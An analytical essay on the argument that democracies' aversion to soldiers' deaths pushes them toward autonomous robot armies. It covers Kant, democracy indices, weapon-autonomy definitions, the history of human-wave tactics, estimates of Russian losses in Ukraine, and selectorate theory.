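# Human-wave tactics, casualty aversion in democracies and the incentive to build autonomous robot armies

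## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

A common argument about military robots holds that democracies have a stronger reason than authoritarian states to build them. On this view, authoritarian governments can take ground by sending infantry forward and accepting enormous losses. Elected governments cannot accept the same losses and stay in office, so they look for machines to use in place of soldiers. Taken to its conclusion, the argument leads to robot forces, which are armies in which machines do most of the fighting and other dangerous work, and some choose their own targets.

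The argument in its present form comes from Russia's war against Ukraine. *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine*, published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, The Strategist, contrasts Russia, which is "willing to expend seemingly endless numbers of people", with Ukraine's government, which is turning to technology to relieve the strain on mobilisation. *Ukraine's drone war comes down to earth*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, similarly says that Ukraine "cannot afford to waste soldiers, so it sends machines first".

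The American version is much older. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military robotics might enable conflict while reducing costs* (2019) traces it to the Second World War. The United States and Britain spent much of that war trying to bomb Germany into submission, and the Americans burned Japanese cities and dropped two atomic bombs in large part to avoid the casualties they expected from an invasion. After 1945 the United States relied even more on air power and sophisticated weapons to offset the numbers of its potential enemies. In Korea and Vietnam this produced very lopsided casualty counts but no victory.

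The Ukrainian and American versions of the argument rest on somewhat different reasons. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and The Strategist's *Better to use (and lose) robots than soldiers* (2026) describes manpower as one of the country's greatest constraints in the war. But a dictatorship can also run short of soldiers, so an argument specifically about democracies needs the further premise that voters punish their leaders for deaths that the army could have withstood militarily.

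Governments are already reorganising their forces around such machines. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the new command on 30 September 2026 to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment across the armed forces. The Pentagon aims to establish it by October 2027 but first needs legislation from Congress. Hegseth cited Ukraine as a lesson in how quickly an army can adapt, not in how many soldiers it can save.

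### The five steps

The argument breaks into five steps, and each of them can be true or false.

1. Some autocracies can spend soldiers freely. Their governments can trade very heavy infantry losses for ground and suffer little for it at home. The image behind this step is the human-wave attack, a frontal assault by densely packed infantry who rely on numbers and speed instead of cover, although many writers use the phrase for any costly infantry assault.

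2. Soldiers' deaths are politically dearer in democracies. The German political scientists Sauer and Schörnig (2012), in *Killer drones*, give two reasons for expecting this. Elected leaders fear that mounting losses will turn the public against a war, and liberal societies place a distinctive value on the life of the individual, soldiers included.

3. Democracies therefore prefer machines. They substitute equipment for soldiers to get the same military result. The roboticists Arkin and Sukhatme (2015), in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, list the attractions as militaries see them: one soldier can do the work of many, the force as a whole can shrink, the government can avoid conscription, and fewer of its own people may die. The weight of this step lies in the word "therefore", since a state might also buy robots because it is rich, or because it cannot find recruits.

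4. Machines can do the soldiers' work. That work includes carrying ammunition, bringing back the wounded, clearing mines, storming a trench and then holding it, and a machine that does one of these well may be useless for another.

5. Forces built this way change the military balance and the risk of war. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons lowers the human cost of an offensive war and with it the political cost. Against a much weaker enemy, they expect less protest at home. Between equals, they expect more low-intensity clashes, any of which could escalate, that is, grow in intensity or spread geographically.

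The claim about consequences does not depend on the claim about motives. If China or Russia builds a robot force for reasons unrelated to voters, its effects on the military balance and on the decision to go to war still need explaining. A motive also does not guarantee a result, because a government may badly want to replace its infantry and find that no machine can do the job.

### Kant on citizens and war

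The idea that people who bear the burdens of a war will be slow to begin one comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant. In *On Perpetual Peace* (1795; English translation 2012), he argued that if a state needed its citizens' consent to go to war, they would think hard before launching "such a dreadful gamble", because they would be bringing its miseries on themselves. They would have to do the fighting, pay for the war out of their own property, repair the devastation afterwards, and carry a debt that new wars would keep them from ever paying off.

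A ruler who owns the state, by contrast, gives up none of his banquets, hunts or palaces when he goes to war. He can therefore decide on it for petty reasons, as if it were "a sort of pleasant outing", and leave the diplomats to find a justification. Later in the essay Kant remarked that such a ruler counts it as his glory to have many thousands ready to die for a cause that does not concern them, while he runs no risk. This is recognisably the modern picture of the autocrat who sacrifices soldiers freely.

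Kant's reasoning supports the argument in two ways. It explains why deaths should weigh more with a government that answers to its citizens. It also explains the worry about robot forces, because if the burden of war makes citizens hesitate, they will hesitate less when their government lifts part of it. Machines lift only part of the burden. They can take over some of the fighting, but citizens still have to pay for the machines, repair the damage and service the debt.

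Kant also assumed that the people who consented to a war would fight it. He wanted states to abolish standing armies over time, partly because he thought that hiring men to kill or be killed used them as "mere machines and tools", but he approved of citizens training voluntarily to defend their country. In a democracy with a professional army, however, most voters who support a war will never serve in it. They feel its deaths, if at all, through relatives, neighbours and the news.

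Scholars disagree about how much restraint Kant expected. On Ernst-Otto Czempiel's reading, the burdens of war are so forbidding that citizens with a real say would practically always refuse it. Sauer and Schörnig point out that Kant wrote only of great caution. Cautious citizens weigh the burdens of war against its benefits, and may still choose war if the burdens look acceptable. The difference matters a good deal for robots, because Czempiel's reading makes a democracy's peacefulness close to a fixed trait, while Sauer and Schörnig's makes it depend on how heavy the burdens are, which technology can change.

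Kant attributed this caution to "republican" states, not democratic ones, and complained that people confused the two. He used "republic" to mean a state with representative government and an executive separate from the legislature. He used "democracy" to mean direct rule by all the people, without that separation, and he considered it a form of despotism. Modern representative democracies are much closer to his republic.

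### What counts as a democracy

An autocracy, or authoritarian state, is a state whose citizens cannot remove the leader through competitive elections. This definition is binary, but researchers who classify real countries have to treat autocracy as a matter of degree.

The largest such effort is Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts a country as an electoral democracy when its elections are free, fair and recurring, all adults can vote, parties and candidates can form and compete, elected officials hold power in practice, and speech, the media and civil society are free enough to give everyone a reasonable chance. Liberal democracy also requires a legislature and courts that check the executive, and a rule of law that protects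 civil liberties equally. V-Dem's liberal democracy index combines both sets of conditions in a score from 0 to 1. Because it includes the added conditions, the index is closer to measuring what Kant called a republic than one based on elections alone would be.

V-Dem counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies in the world at the end of 2025. About 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies, including 28% of the world's people in closed autocracies, which do not let rival parties compete for power at all. Another 7% lived in liberal democracies. The remaining 19% lived in what *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, calls a democratic shell, where elections are still free and fair but the checks on the government are badly damaged.

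Other scholars use the Polity scale, which runs from –10 for a strongly autocratic state to 10 for a strongly democratic one. Sauer and Schörnig treated a score of 6 or more as safely democratic. They applied that threshold to a 2011 list of 34 countries with medium or heavy military drones and counted 24 democracies. They also advised readers to treat any such index with caution.

Many states lie close to any line a researcher draws between democracies and autocracies. V-Dem marks a "grey zone" of countries that its margin of error could place on either side, according to a summary of its data for 2024 by Democracy Without Borders, an international campaign group. V-Dem also counts India among the autocracies, which can be surprising because Indian parties compete hard for votes.

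The two countries that dominate discussion of robot forces are also awkward cases. Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over fifty years. They rate Congress's power to constrain the president at its lowest in more than a century and freedom of expression at its lowest in sixty years, but judge elections largely unaffected. An American president can therefore still lose office over a war, but Congress is less able to stop him from starting it. Their report lists Ukraine among the populous East European countries where democracy has declined at some point in the past two decades, so calling the war simply a contest between a democracy and an autocracy leaves out part of the picture.

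### Remote control, supervision and autonomy

"Robot" covers machines that differ greatly in how much they do without a person. Arkin and Sukhatme use "autonomy" to mean a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. By this definition, a machine can be autonomous in one task and not in another. A ground robot, meaning an uncrewed vehicle that travels on land, may steer itself around a crater while a soldier at a screen controls every shot.

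For weapons, the most important task is choosing and attacking a target. In a remote-controlled system, a person at a distance directs both the movement and the fire. *Drone wall robot shield*, from the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, describes a current example, a Ukrainian ground robot that carries an Igla anti-aircraft missile. The 28th Mechanised Brigade drives the robot and fires the missile at low-flying aircraft by remote control while the crew stays under cover.

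An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. This is essentially the Pentagon's definition from Directive 3000.09, the American policy on such weapons, as reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The Pentagon also counts weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves while an operator watches and can override them, which specialists call having a human "on the loop".

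The American company Anduril markets its Altius 600 and 700 drones as human-supervised. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a team under one operator. But according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Used that way, the drones belong in a different Pentagon category, semi-autonomous weapons, which have a human "in the loop" and may attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

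The clearest recent candidate for a weapon with no one in or on the loop is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that circles in search of a target and then crashes into it). Russia deployed it in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and strike a target with no operator and no radio contact. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and destroy enemy radars on its own since the early 1990s, though radars are a far narrower class of target.

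The Altius shows that the same machine can change category when its owner changes the rules for using it, and an outsider often cannot tell which rules apply. Analysts still disagree about the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. Some concluded from a United Nations report on its use in Libya that it had attacked without a link to its operators, but its manufacturer disputes that it acted autonomously. Just Security notes that different groups also use competing definitions of "autonomous weapon", and a White House memorandum in 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes unarmed machines, however autonomous, so a robot that drives itself to the front with water is not a weapon under the policy, even though it has taken over a soldier's dangerous job.

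### Why the difference matters

Remote control is enough to take a soldier out of danger. If a robot carries ammunition across the kill zone, the person steering it does not have to cross. The kill zone is the belt on both sides of a front line where drones can find and hit almost anything that moves. *Networked for War*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy at West Point, describes Ukraine's aim as keeping soldiers out of the kill zone where possible, not replacing them.

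Remote-controlled robots still need people to operate them. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, observes that each additional drone generally requires another operator. A single trip can require hours of uninterrupted control, because the robots typically have a top speed of 15 kilometres per hour and routes through the kill zone now run 15 to 20 kilometres. An army that replaces riflemen with remote-controlled robots moves its soldiers to safer work, but it may not need many fewer of them.

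The radio link is the other weak point. Makers designed many early Ukrainian ground robots for a control range of two to five kilometres, well short of the distances they now cover. Operators switch between radio, satellite, fibre-optic cable and airborne relays, and Russia tries to jam what it can. When the video feed breaks, the robot may be stranded in a crater or on an open road until somebody restores the connection or a drone destroys the robot.

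Autonomy would ease both problems. A machine that can find its way without a signal does not stop when the enemy jams it, and one person can supervise several machines that do not need constant steering. Little of this has reached the battlefield. Bidochko cites an estimate by the head of Ark Robotics, which makes such machines, that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most systems that people call autonomous follow set routes or avoid simple obstacles, while operators still make the important decisions.

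Remote control is therefore enough for a government that wants only to spare its soldiers' lives. Jamming and a shortage of operators push armies towards autonomy, and an army can face both under any kind of government.

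## How human-wave attacks work and what they cost

Armies have sent packed infantry running at machine guns, though less often than the phrase "human wave" suggests. People who claim that some autocracies can sacrifice soldiers freely usually picture such attacks, but Russia's infantry in Ukraine now mostly advances in small groups and still suffers enormous losses.

### The definition and the arithmetic

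Edward O'Dowd, a US Army analyst, defines the human wave strictly in *Chinese Military Strategy in the Third Indochina War* (2007). He counts a frontal assault by packed infantry only if the attackers make no attempt to shield themselves or hide their movement. The commander wants as many men as possible to reach the defenders, who may break or fall back under the shock of hand-to-hand fighting.

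Soldiers in a human-wave attack run at the defenders in a crowd, giving up cover for speed and numbers. If they crawled from one piece of cover to the next, they would be harder to hit, but they would stay under fire for longer and fewer of them would arrive together. Whether the charge succeeds depends on how many of them the defenders can hit before the crowd arrives.

Take an invented example. Three hundred men have to cross 200 metres of open ground, which takes them 100 seconds. If the defenders hit one man each second, they hit 100 and the other 200 arrive. If only 100 men had set out, nobody would have arrived, because defenders with plenty of targets hit as many men as their weapons allow, however many are coming. The number who get across is:

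attackers − (hits per second × seconds of exposure)

The formula shows why attacking in large numbers can work and how easily it can fail. A few more machine guns might raise the defenders' fire to three hits a second, and then none of the 300 attackers would arrive. Artillery makes matters worse for the attacker because a shell hits more men when they are tightly packed, so extra attackers add to the losses as well as to the survivors. In China in the 1930s, Japanese infantry broke through with massed charges against troops who had few machine guns. When Japanese units charged well-armed American positions in the Pacific a few years later, they usually failed with crippling losses.

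Drones lengthen the time attackers are exposed to fire. If drones can find and hit the same 300 men over 10 kilometres, the crossing takes 5,000 seconds at the same pace. Even if the defenders hit just one man every 20 seconds, a twentieth of the original rate, only 50 get across. The example is crude, because nobody carrying a rifle and ammunition keeps up that pace for 10 kilometres, and real units lie down or turn back long before the last man falls.

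A human-wave charge needs little training or organisation, but according to O'Dowd it takes great courage, high morale or coercion to make men run into fire. The tactic therefore suits an army that is short of training or firepower but can motivate and control its soldiers. Such an army can exist under any kind of government.

### Frontal assaults by democracies

O'Dowd counts American armies in the Civil War and European armies in the First World War among those that made human-wave attacks. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, the British army suffered about 57,000 casualties, including more than 19,000 killed. Many were hit while walking in lines across open ground. The attack does not fully fit the strict definition, because British guns had shelled the German trenches for a week beforehand to protect the infantry, but the shelling left too many machine guns intact.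 Britain continued the offensive until November.

Voters in Britain in 1916 and the United States in the 1860s could remove a government, though neither country would meet V-Dem's requirement that all adults can vote, because neither let women vote in national elections. Abraham Lincoln faced re-election in November 1864, after months of fighting in Virginia with extremely heavy casualties, and won.

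Democracies have also launched frontal assaults with heavy casualties, although these cases are old. Vietnam, the deadliest American war since 1945, killed 58,220 Americans over many years.

### China in Korea

The phrase "human wave" owes much of its popularity to the Korean War, in which China intervened in October 1950. Americans who studied the fighting closely thought the phrase misleading. The combat historian S. L. A. Marshall examined about 50 actions from the first winter in *Commentary on Infantry Operations and Weapons Usage in Korea* (1951). He assembled the survivors of a company soon after a fight and had them reconstruct it together. Historians have since challenged the firing statistics in his work on the Second World War, but his description of Chinese attacks rests on detailed accounts from the units that faced them.

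Marshall complained that newspapers and some official documents used the word "mass" far too loosely. Chinese infantry usually attacked in several thin, widely spaced lines. Ridges, ravines and outcrops spread the men out further, so no single weapon was likely to have a clear field of fire against many of them at once. He did record exceptions, such as Chipyong-ni in February 1951, where Chinese troops advanced in fairly solid ranks and the American defenders cut them down in large numbers. He cited the Red Army's attacks on the Germans in Ukraine during the Second World War as real massed assaults.

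Much of what outsiders called a human wave was a method that specialists call the "short attack". It went roughly as follows.

1. Small teams approached at night, on a narrow front, towards the weakest point of the defence.
2. They crawled to within grenade range and attacked by surprise.
3. If the first teams failed, more teams struck the same point until they opened a gap.
4. The main force went through the gap and attacked the defenders from behind.

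The Chinese reduced the time they were exposed to fire by hiding, whereas a human wave does so by running. Marshall found that defenders typically recognised the attackers at between 15 and 150 yards, which was too close and too late for artillery to help much. He estimated that infantry weapons, including mortars and grenades, inflicted more than half of Chinese losses.

The attacks could still be very wasteful. Chinese units had poor communications and were under tight political control, so they often kept attacking the same point until they broke through or ran out of ammunition, whatever their chances. Their persistence left a strong impression on the soldiers facing them. Roy Appleman, a US Army historian, observed that journalists and military officials later used "human wave" to suggest overwhelming numbers on a broad front. American soldiers joked about this, asking how many hordes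 there were in a Chinese platoon.

The phrase "human wave" still appears even in official histories. A U.S. Army account of the fighting at Unsan in November 1950 uses it but describes an encirclement, in which Chinese troops went around the flanks of the American positions and blocked the road behind them.

According to an unsigned article on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the Chinese needed so many men even for these more skilful attacks because they were short of equipment. Only a quarter to a third of their infantry had rifles, and most of the rest carried only grenades. A better-equipped army would have used artillery and machine guns to pin the defenders down while another force went around them. The Chinese used infantry for both jobs. According to the article, this was their most common tactic, and they made short attacks only at times. Both tactics substituted soldiers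 for equipment, the reverse of what advocates of military robots want.

The same article describes true human waves as an occasional tactic late in the war, after so many veterans had died that units relied on raw recruits. Its text cites no evidence for the timing, and Marshall's research ended too early to check it, but it fits O'Dowd's point about untrained troops. According to the Chinese commander Peng Dehuai, China had lost roughly half of its initial force in Korea by mid-January 1951. Cold and supply failures each caused more of those losses than combat did.

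### China in Vietnam and Iran at Basra

China had given up the short attack by 1953 but returned to it when it invaded Vietnam in 1979. O'Dowd attributes the war to China's support for its Cambodian ally, the Khmer Rouge, rather than to the border dispute commonly given as the cause. The Chinese army had fallen behind as its modernisation stalled during the Cultural Revolution, but it still had more firepower than its opponent. O'Dowd considers its infantry attacks a rare case of an army wasting such an advantage. A shortage of weapons can largely explain China's use of these attacks in Korea, but not in Vietnam.

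China withdrew in March 1979. *Strategy in Regional Conflict*, a study of the campaign, judges it a strategic success overall, but finds that China lost prestige and bargaining power because it did not win an early, conclusive victory. It partly attributes China's military reforms in the following decades to the campaign's results, which suggests that even a government with very many soldiers had reason to want a better-equipped army.

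Iran provides the best-known example of religious belief driving men forward. In July 1982, after recovering most of the territory it had lost to Iraq, Iran launched Operation Ramadan towards the Iraqi city of Basra. Kaveh Farrokh's history *Iran at War* (2011) puts the number of Revolutionary Guards and Basij, a volunteer militia, in the first assault at over 100,000. Basij recruits signed forms nicknamed "Passports to Paradise", received about a week of training and went directly to the front. Sometimes an actor on a white horse rode along the lines as Imam Hussein, the martyr whom Shia Muslims revere.

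The Iraqis had learned of the plan beforehand and were waiting behind minefields, machine guns, artillery and dug-in tanks. The first Iranian attack still overran their forward line and got as far as 16 kilometres into Iraq, but Iraqi armour and aircraft then struck the attackers from the front and flanks and drove them back almost to the border. Further attacks ended similarly, because the men who survived crossing the open ground then had to hold off tanks without adequate supplies or air support.

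By early August Iran held about 50 square kilometres of new ground. Common estimates put the dead at about 12,000 Iranians and 5,000 Iraqis, or roughly 240 Iranian dead per square kilometre. Not all of the Iranian dead were Basij, since Iranian armoured divisions also took part, and Iran lost about 300 tanks. Because the Revolutionary Guards and the regular army were rivals, the militia often attacked without support from Iran's tanks and artillery.

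### What Russia's assaults are for

Ukrainian officers, Western media and prominent Russian military bloggers have described Russian human waves, beginning with the battle for Bakhmut in 2022 and 2023. Similar reports came from Vuhledar and Avdiivka. Russian soldiers call the attacks "meat storms". In interviews the BBC released in February 2026, one soldier described losing 200 men from his regiment in three days.

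Many of these attacks are mass infantry assaults only in the wider sense, because the men do not advance in dense crowds. *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine*, a January 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how commanders send small, often poorly trained squads towards Ukrainian positions to draw fire, with some support from armoured or light vehicles. If the defenders shoot, they reveal where they are. More soldiers may then attack to map the position in greater detail, and Russia hits it with artillery, drones and glide bombs, which have wings so that aircraft can release them from far away.

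A soldier in the first squad thus serves largely as a sensor. He can be useful to his commanders even if he never reaches a trench, so this kind of assault differs from the charge in the calculation above. Repeated attacks also use up the defenders' ammunition and deprive them of sleep. CSIS calls the strategy attrition and says Russia has accepted high casualties in the hope of eventually wearing down both Ukraine's army and its society.

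Russia has gained little ground. It seized about 3,604 square kilometres of Ukraine in 2024 and 4,831 in 2025, together less than 1.5% of the country. CSIS estimates Russian casualties in 2025 at 415,000, or about 86 for each square kilometre taken that year. This figure includes the wounded and missing as well as the killed, so it is not comparable with the count of Iranian dead.

Russia took nearly two years to advance about 50 kilometres and capture the city of Pokrovsk, an average of 70 metres a day. CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure*, published in July 2026, puts the most prominent recent offensives on both sides at roughly the pace of the Battle of the Somme. In April and May 2026, Russia lost about 400 square kilometres more than it took.

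Bad infantry tactics only partly explain Russia's slow advance. Minefields, fortifications and drones slow both sides, and Ukraine's most significant counterattack in the first half of 2026 averaged about 90 metres a day, the same as Russia's fastest major offensive in that period. The tactics do more to explain how many men Russia loses for each metre it gains. According to CSIS, Ukraine typically does not send infantry into the kill zone on foot, while Russia may send in up to half a dozen men at a time.

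### How Russia gets men to advance

At Bakhmut, Russia relied heavily on prisoners. The Wagner Group, a mercenary company, recruited them from penal colonies and promised pardons to those who survived six months at the front. The army later formed its own convict assault units, Storm-Z and Storm-V. TVP World, a Polish news channel, reported a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia had sent up to 180,000 convicts to fight by late 2024.

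Most other recruits sign up for money. In July 2024 President Vladimir Putin doubled the federal signing bonus to 400,000 roubles, then about $4,600, and Moscow's city government was offering its own bonus of 1.9 million roubles, about $22,000. These were large sums in poorer regions of Russia.

Once at the front, soldiers also face threats. Some have told journalists that troops behind them would shoot anyone who retreated. This testimony is good evidence that commanders make such threats, but a few interviews cannot show how common the threats are or how often anyone carries them out.

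The bonuses suggest that even an autocracy has a limited supply of willing soldiers and cannot lose them freely. Russia has avoided another mass call-up since September 2022, and instead pays most of its new soldiers to enlist, in a country that is short of workers. CSIS reported in its January study that the government had borrowed at home and raised taxes to pay for the war. Roughly half of the state budget went on the armed forces, the arms industry, domestic security and debt. In October 2024 Russia also received soldiers from North Korea, who helped it fight in the Kursk region.

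### Counting Russia's dead

The Russian government does not publish its losses, and its statistics agency, Rosstat, stopped publishing the relevant mortality data in mid-2025. In November 2026 two hacker groups, the Belarusian Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow, announced that they had broken into Rosstat's network. They gave journalists millions of anonymous death records.

Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) explains how two independent Russian news outlets, Mediazona and Meduza, used leaked Rosstat data. Most records appeared in several versions, and removing the duplicates left about 11.7 million deaths from all causes since 2021. The journalists concluded that the data were genuine after checking them against their own list of named soldiers, the national register of inheritance cases, other leaked databases, court rulings and figures Rosstat had already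 published. The records showed at least 490,000 military deaths in the war by the end of September 2026.

That number is too low, because many dead soldiers do not yet have a death record. Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the share of late registrations has risen dramatically since 2024. When nobody can recover a soldier's body, the army lists him as missing, and a court may declare him dead much later. The two outlets modelled this delay and estimated more than 700,000 deaths in total.

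Other journalists worked from the same leak, and Meduza's *A leak from Russia's federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026) compares their results. Counts of registered deaths range only from 474,000 to just over 499,000, mainly because outlets treated unclear causes of death differently. Estimates of the full total vary more, since each depends on a model. The Russian outlet iStories left out everyone whom a court had declared dead, a group with more than 40,000 registered deaths. Novaya Gazeta Europe projected future registrations from past ones but, as far as Meduza could tell, did not allow for several changes that had made it easier to declare a soldier dead.

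| Source of estimate | Up to | Dead | Killed, wounded and missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediazona and Meduza, registered deaths only | September 2026 | 490,000 | – |
| Mediazona and Meduza, full total | September 2026 | 700,000 to 720,000 | – |
| Novaya Gazeta Europe, full total | Autumn 2026 | 670,000 | – |
| iStories, full total without court declarations | Autumn 2026 | 611,000 | – |
| CSIS | June 2026 | 400,000 to 450,000 | 1.4 million |

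All of these sources have a point of view. The hackers oppose the Russian government, and the exiled journalists broadly do too. CSIS uses its figures to argue for more Western aid to Ukraine and tougher sanctions on Russia. It also warned in January that all sides have reasons to inflate or understate the numbers. The leak deserves the most weight because its records come from the Russian state, which has reason to hide deaths but not to invent them.

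CSIS's estimate of the dead now looks too low, because three more months of fighting cannot explain a gap of at least 250,000 deaths. Ukraine's General Staff benefits from high figures, but it may not have exaggerated much. It estimates that about 1.5 million Russians have been killed or wounded, according to *450,000 RUSSIAN DEAD* (Pinner, 2026), a newsletter written from Ukraine. If 700,000 of them are dead, that is nearly half of all casualties, compared with less than a third in CSIS's figures. Either an unusually large share of the wounded die, perhaps because drones prevent anyone from evacuating them, or the totals miss many of the wounded.

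The Kremlin rejects outside estimates, and its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in January 2026 that such reports were not reliable. Mediazona, the BBC and a team of volunteers have established a minimum by counting the dead by name. According to PBS, by early 2026 they had collected the names of more than 160,000 troops killed on the Russian side from news reports, social media and government websites.

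Ukraine's losses are smaller in absolute terms. CSIS estimates 525,000 to 625,000 Ukrainian casualties by June 2026, including 125,000 to 150,000 dead. It estimates that Russia suffered two to three casualties for every Ukrainian one during most of the war, and nearly eight in the first half of 2026. Between CSIS's two studies, the Russian total rose by about 200,000 and the Ukrainian total by about 25,000, consistent with that last ratio. But the Ukrainian estimate has a range of 100,000, so a modest error in it would change the ratio a great deal.

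### Whether Russia can replace its losses

Russia suffered 30,000 to 34,000 casualties and recruited about 27,000 men each month in the first half of 2026, according to CSIS. James Ford, a British diplomat, said in early 2026 that Russian losses "now exceed sustainable recruitment and replacement rates", according to KION, a Californian television station.

An army whose casualties exceed its recruitment may not shrink, because some of the wounded return to the front. On CSIS's figures, if one casualty in four returned to duty, new recruits would more than replace the rest. If the leaked figure for the share of casualties who died is correct, fewer men can return, and Russia's position is worse than the monthly totals suggest. Putin said in December 2025 that about 700,000 Russian troops were in Ukraine, according to the German broadcaster DW. The journalists estimate that about as many had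 died by September 2026.

Officials can confuse deaths with total casualties. NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, said that Russia had lost 1,000 men a day in December 2025, and specified that he meant dead, "not seriously wounded". CSIS put the average for that year at just under 35,000 casualties a month, including the wounded. Both figures can be right only if very few Russian casualties survived.

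### From assault to infiltration

In May 2026 *The Telegraph* reported that Russia was phasing out its "meat grinder" attacks in favor of small groups that move slowly and under concealment, slip through gaps between Ukrainian positions and regroup behind them. The change was gradual. CSIS's January study had already quoted the retired Australian general Mick Ryan on Russia's "evolving infiltration ground tactics", and CSIS's July study describes Russia using such tactics instead of head-on assaults.

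A machine-gunner facing a crowd has more targets than he can hit, so extra attackers improve the others' chances. Over a wide kill zone, defenders may have more drones than visible targets, and then the attackers' best protection is to stay hidden. Suppose a pair of soldiers has a 10% chance of being spotted and hit in each kilometre. About 35 pairs in 100 will cross 10 kilometres. At 20% per kilometre, about 11 will. Sending more pairs gets more men across but makes none of them safer, and bunching them together makes them easier to see.

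The distances in the example are realistic. CSIS reported in January that vehicles had difficulty moving within 15 kilometres of the front, so infantry had to walk 10 to 15 kilometres to reach their positions. By July it put the width of the kill zone at 20 to 40 kilometres and cited estimates that drones caused more than 90% of Russian casualties.

Analysts at the Critical Threats Project, an American research group, consider infiltration more effective than the older assaults. CSIS accepts that small groups avoid the catastrophic losses of a massed attack, but says that drones catch many of them on the way and that the number of small attacks keeps total casualties high. Soldiers who get through take isolated pockets of ground but do not collapse the Ukrainian line.

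The 2026 figures support CSIS's assessment of Russian casualties. Monthly losses in the first half of the year were only slightly below the 2025 average, even though Russia was gaining less ground. Later estimates are higher. *What Record Russian Losses Mean* (Tannehill, 2026), a personal newsletter, cites Ukrainian and NATO estimates of about 50,000 Russian casualties in September, including some 28,000 killed. Ukraine and NATO are both hostile to Russia, and one month may not be typical. But if the figure is even roughly right, Russia suffered more casualties that September, when it was already using infiltration tactics, than in an average month of 2025.

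## The political price of soldiers' deaths in democracies and autocracies

In October 1993, days after 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, President Bill Clinton announced that US troops would leave Somalia. Vladimir Putin has stayed in power through a war that has probably killed more than 700,000 Russian soldiers. This comparison alone doesn't establish that soldiers' deaths do more political damage to elected leaders, because the two wars differed at least as much as the two governments did.

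Political scientists use the term "casualty sensitivity" for how far support for a war, or for the leader waging it, falls as the country's own soldiers are killed or wounded. They know most about the United States, because it often fights wars and its public is polled frequently. There is much less evidence from autocracies, partly because people there may not tell pollsters what they think.

### Selectorate theory

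*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, gives the most developed explanation of why governments should differ. It describes every government by the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of that group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a large democracy the winning coalition contains millions of voters, while in a military dictatorship it may be a few dozen generals and officials.

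The argument then goes in four steps.

1. A leader wants to stay in office and has a limited budget for keeping the coalition loyal.
2. He can spend it on private goods that only the coalition receives, such as cash, contracts and jobs, or on public goods that everyone receives, such as security.
3. Private goods become poor value as the coalition grows. A billion dollars gives 1,000 supporters a million dollars each, but gives 10 million supporters only $100 each.
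4. A leader with a large coalition therefore depends on policies that work for the public. A leader with a small one can survive a failed policy if he keeps paying his supporters, who know that many other people would like to take their places.

A lost war is a failed policy in this sense. Democratic leaders should therefore be choosy about the wars they start and put more resources into winning them, while an autocrat should hold some back for his supporters. The historical record fits the prediction about choosiness. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies had won 93% of the wars they started since 1816, against about 60% for dictatorships.

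A ruler who depends on a small coalition can keep its members' families out of the army altogether, and can richly compensate any that still lose a son. A government that needs the votes of half the country cannot do that for all its supporters. Without this protection, having a small coalition would not reduce the political damage from soldiers' deaths, because small and large coalitions would lose the same share of their members. Suppose a country of 10 million adults recruits its army at random and loses 10,000 soldiers. A coalition of 1,000 would lose about one member and a coalition of 5 million about 5,000, which is one in a thousand either way.

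Russia's recruitment of prisoners and of men from poor regions follows this logic. According to journalists who count Russia's dead by name, men from Tuva and Buryatia, two poor Siberian regions, have died at many times the rate of men from Moscow. Democracies with volunteer armies concentrate their losses too, though less sharply. *The Casualty Gap* (2010), by Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen, found that since the Korean War, American war dead have come disproportionately from poorer and less educated communities. Families there can vote, but there are rarely enough of them to decide a national election.

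According to selectorate theory, democratic leaders also have a strong reason to fear defeat, apart from any fear of casualties. Robots that spared soldiers but made defeat more likely would be a poor choice for such a leader.

### How support falls as deaths mount

The American political scientist John Mueller made the classic measurement of casualty sensitivity in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973). He compared polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars and found that support had declined in much the same way in both. It fell with the logarithm of cumulative casualties:

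support = a − b × log₁₀(casualties so far)

Here *a* sets the starting level, and *b* is the number of percentage points that support loses each time casualties grow tenfold. Mueller put *b* at about 15. Support therefore falls by about 15 points as deaths rise from 100 to 1,000, and by another 15 as they rise from 1,000 to 10,000. Mueller argued that this happens because people with doubts about a war abandon it early, when losses are modest, and the remaining supporters are much harder to sway.

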